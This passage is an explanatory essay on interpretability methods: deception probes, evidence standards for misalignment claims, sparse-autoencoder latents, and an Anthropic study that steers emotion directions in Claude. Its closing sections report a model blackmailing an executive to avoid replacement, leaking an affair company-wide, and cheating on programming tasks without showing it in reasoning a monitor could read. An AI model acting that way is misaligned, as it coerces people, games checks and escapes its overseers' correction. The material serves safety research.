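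The absence of a flag is more informative here than a flag. The probe misses 14 of the 100 deceptive answers, so about one in 676 unflagged answers is deceptive, compared with one in 100 overall. But 10 of the 14 it misses are atypical. If all the model's deceptive answers were atypical, the probe would miss half of them.

An alarm still raises the probability of deception from 1% to 16%, which is a good reason to look more closely. Suppose a second method catches 80% of deceptive answers and flags 5% of honest ones, and its errors are unrelated to the probe's. Of the 536 answers the probe flagged, the second method would flag about 69 deceptive and 23 honest ones, for a precision of 75%. A second probe that responded to the same stereotype might flag all 536 again and add no information.

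These calculations also assume we know which answers are deceptive. When Gupta and colleagues had language models re-score the same outputs from research on another kind of misbehaviour, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model did the scoring and how it treated borderline scores. Label uncertainty of that size would affect any estimate of a probe's precision.

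### Evidence that the model used it

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence for claims about misaligned behaviour:

- *Behavioural* evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate in a specified setting, for example that it gives customers false answers in 5% of test conversations.
- *Functional* evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has an effect that matters for safety, for example that customers believe the answers and give up valid claims. If the effect is on people, the evidence should normally include people.
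- *Causal-mechanistic* evidence shows why the behaviour happens. It requires interventions and tests of other explanations.

The levels apply to different claims, and a study need not go through them in order. Researchers could establish a narrow mechanism without knowing whether it ever harms anyone. Gupta and colleagues think behavioural evidence can justify monitoring a model, but they would treat claims about its intentions as unsupported without causal evidence. Critics may answer that waiting for such evidence is dangerous if the possible harm is catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues agree that people may have to act on weak evidence, but object to describing it as strong. An unexplained alarm from a deception probe could therefore justify an investigation, but not the claim that the model meant to deceive.

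A 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues of how models refuse harmful requests provides an example of causal evidence. They found a direction that seemed to control refusal and removed it from the activations. The models then stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general tests barely changed, so the intervention hadn't simply damaged them. In the warranty case, researchers could remove the "deception" latent and check whether the model still answers no. They would need to compare the result with the effect of removing other latents that are about as active. If the answer stayed the same, the latent might still detect deception well, since the best direction for predicting a behaviour is often different from the best one for changing it.

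Researchers can find out which proposition matters by replacing information instead of removing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses latents from a test that transfers part of a model's activation for Tokyo into a sentence about Paris. If the transferred part represents the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but give the same answers as before about its language and continent.

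An intervention is necessary because latents that look alike by what activates them can have different effects. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare several kinds of similarity. If later layers changed the output in a simple linear way, the similarity of two latents' effects would be

similarity of effects = similarity of activity × cosine of their directions after the later layers

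Suppose two latents have an activity similarity of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.2, which multiply to give an effect similarity of 0.18. Two others have an activity similarity of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9, which gives 0.45. Grouping latents by activity would put the first two together, while grouping them by effect would put the other two together. A drawback of measuring effect similarity this way is that latents that are never active on the same input always score 0, even if one promotes lying in emails and the other promotes lying in conversation.

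In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to describe both what activates a latent and which words become more likely when the latent is strengthened. Both descriptions were good enough to compare for 215 latents in Gemma 2 2B, and for 70.7% of those latents they did not express the same concept. One latent responded to tourism and promoted "Malibu" and "Kauai". Another responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

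The 70.7% figure makes labels look worse than they are. Promoting "Malibu" is no evidence that a tourism latent is mislabelled, because a concept of tourism should bring destinations to mind. Liu and colleagues found a sensible connection like this for most of the 70.7% (63.7% of all latents) and none for the remaining 7%. But a label can mislead even when the connection is sensible. One latent responded to "alone" and promoted "horrible" and "cruel", so its label would not tell us that it makes a text more negative.

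The effect of a single latent can also change with context. Hoang and colleagues removed each latent in up to 64 contexts and compared how the scores of all possible next words changed. They measured consistency mainly by the average cosine between these changes. Across three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, 10,632 latents related to facts about cities had enough data to analyse. Only 25 had effects that mostly pointed in one direction.

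A latent can be important even if its effects are inconsistent. When a model had to match words to labels given in the prompt, removing nine latents together reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active ones left it at 93.6% on average. A latent with inconsistent effects can also have a stable role. If it helps the model copy a word, removing it should make "apple" less likely in one context and "car" in another. These two effects are at right angles even though the latent does the same job both times. To show that a model used deception in the warranty case, researchers would therefore have to intervene in that case or in very similar ones, because the effect may differ elsewhere.

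### Is the model at fault, or the instrument?

When a unit fails a test, the model may still have the concept even though the SAE captured it poorly. Each SAE design misses concepts that don't fit the geometry it assumes, so Hindupur and colleagues designed a new one, SpaDE, for concepts that no flat boundary can separate and concepts that take up different numbers of dimensions. SpaDE found concepts that the other designs had missed, so those misses came from the SAEs.

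Suppose a "bird" latent is off for penguins. Besides trying a probe or a different kind of SAE, researchers can check the model's own answers, which narrows down the explanation further:

| Does the model treat penguins as birds? | Does another method detect "bird"? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The SAE split or missed the concept |
| Yes | No | The information is in another layer or token, or in a form that neither method can read |
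| No | Yes | The model has the information but doesn't use it, or the other method worked out the answer itself |
| No | No | The model probably doesn't know that penguins are birds |

A flexible enough probe could learn to identify birds from facts the model encodes about beaks and eggs, even if the model never combined those facts. The probe's success would then be better evidence of what the probe learned than of how the model reasons.

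What counts as a mistake also depends on the claim. If a model classifies whales as fish, a "fish" latent that responds to whales is wrong about whales but accurately reflects the model's classification. Someone checking whether a text is about fish should compare the latent with the facts, while someone studying how the model reasons should compare it with the model's own classifications, including the mistaken ones.

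### A developer's test of emotion concepts

Developers already use concept units to assess their own models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic lists SAE latents among the tools it tried for investigating the model's behaviour. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes in detail how researchers looked for directions that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested their role in blackmail and cheating.

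Researchers had a model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". The direction for an emotion was the average activation over its stories minus the average over all the emotions. The researchers then removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text, to reduce influences unrelated to emotion. Stories written to convey an emotion are likely to be typical examples of it, so these directions could easily have captured stereotypes.

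Several tests addressed this worry. The directions responded appropriately to situations that suggested an emotion without naming it. For example, the direction for "desperate" responded to an eviction notice. In a particularly good paired control, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The message is equally cheerful whether the dose is 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, so the wording alone can't explain why, in later layers, the direction for "terrified" was more active for the dangerous dose.

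The researchers also found that early layers responded similarly to "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion, but in later layers the response to the negated version fell almost to zero. When a text described two people with different emotions and later returned to one of them, the model's representation of that person's emotion became active again. A readout from an early layer could therefore fail to reflect a negation or link an emotion to the wrong person.

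The researchers did not trust one of their probes, despite its good test results. They wanted to know whether the model continuously represents a character's emotion, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. A probe trained on such dialogues identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of new examples, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary texts that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suggest that if the model does keep track of a hidden emotion, it may do so in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or retrieve it from earlier text only when needed.

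For the claim that the model uses these representations, the main evidence comes from steering. In one scenario, the model is working as a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced. It also learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too well to attempt blackmail. They added or subtracted directions at 5% of the usual size of the activations:

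| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so not every negative emotion has the effect that "desperate" does. Without steering, the "desperate" direction was also more active on versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail, although there were only six versions. These results are good causal evidence that a representation of desperation can make blackmail more likely, but weaker evidence about why the model chose blackmail in any particular unsteered run. Subtracting a fixed amount of "desperate" may push the activation below its normal level, so the drop to 0% doesn't show that ordinary desperation caused the original 22% blackmail rate.

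The blackmail rate also leaves out some of the worst behaviour. When the researchers subtracted twice as much "calm", the model often told the whole company about the affair, which did not count as blackmail.

Steering had a similar effect on programming tasks that the model could complete only by cheating. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to 70% as the researchers went from subtracting the "desperate" direction to adding it. In one example, the steered model cheated with no sign of desperation in its written reasoning, so a monitor that only read the text would have missed the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whoever it belongs to, and not a lasting state of the assistant. They do not conclude that the model feels desperate.
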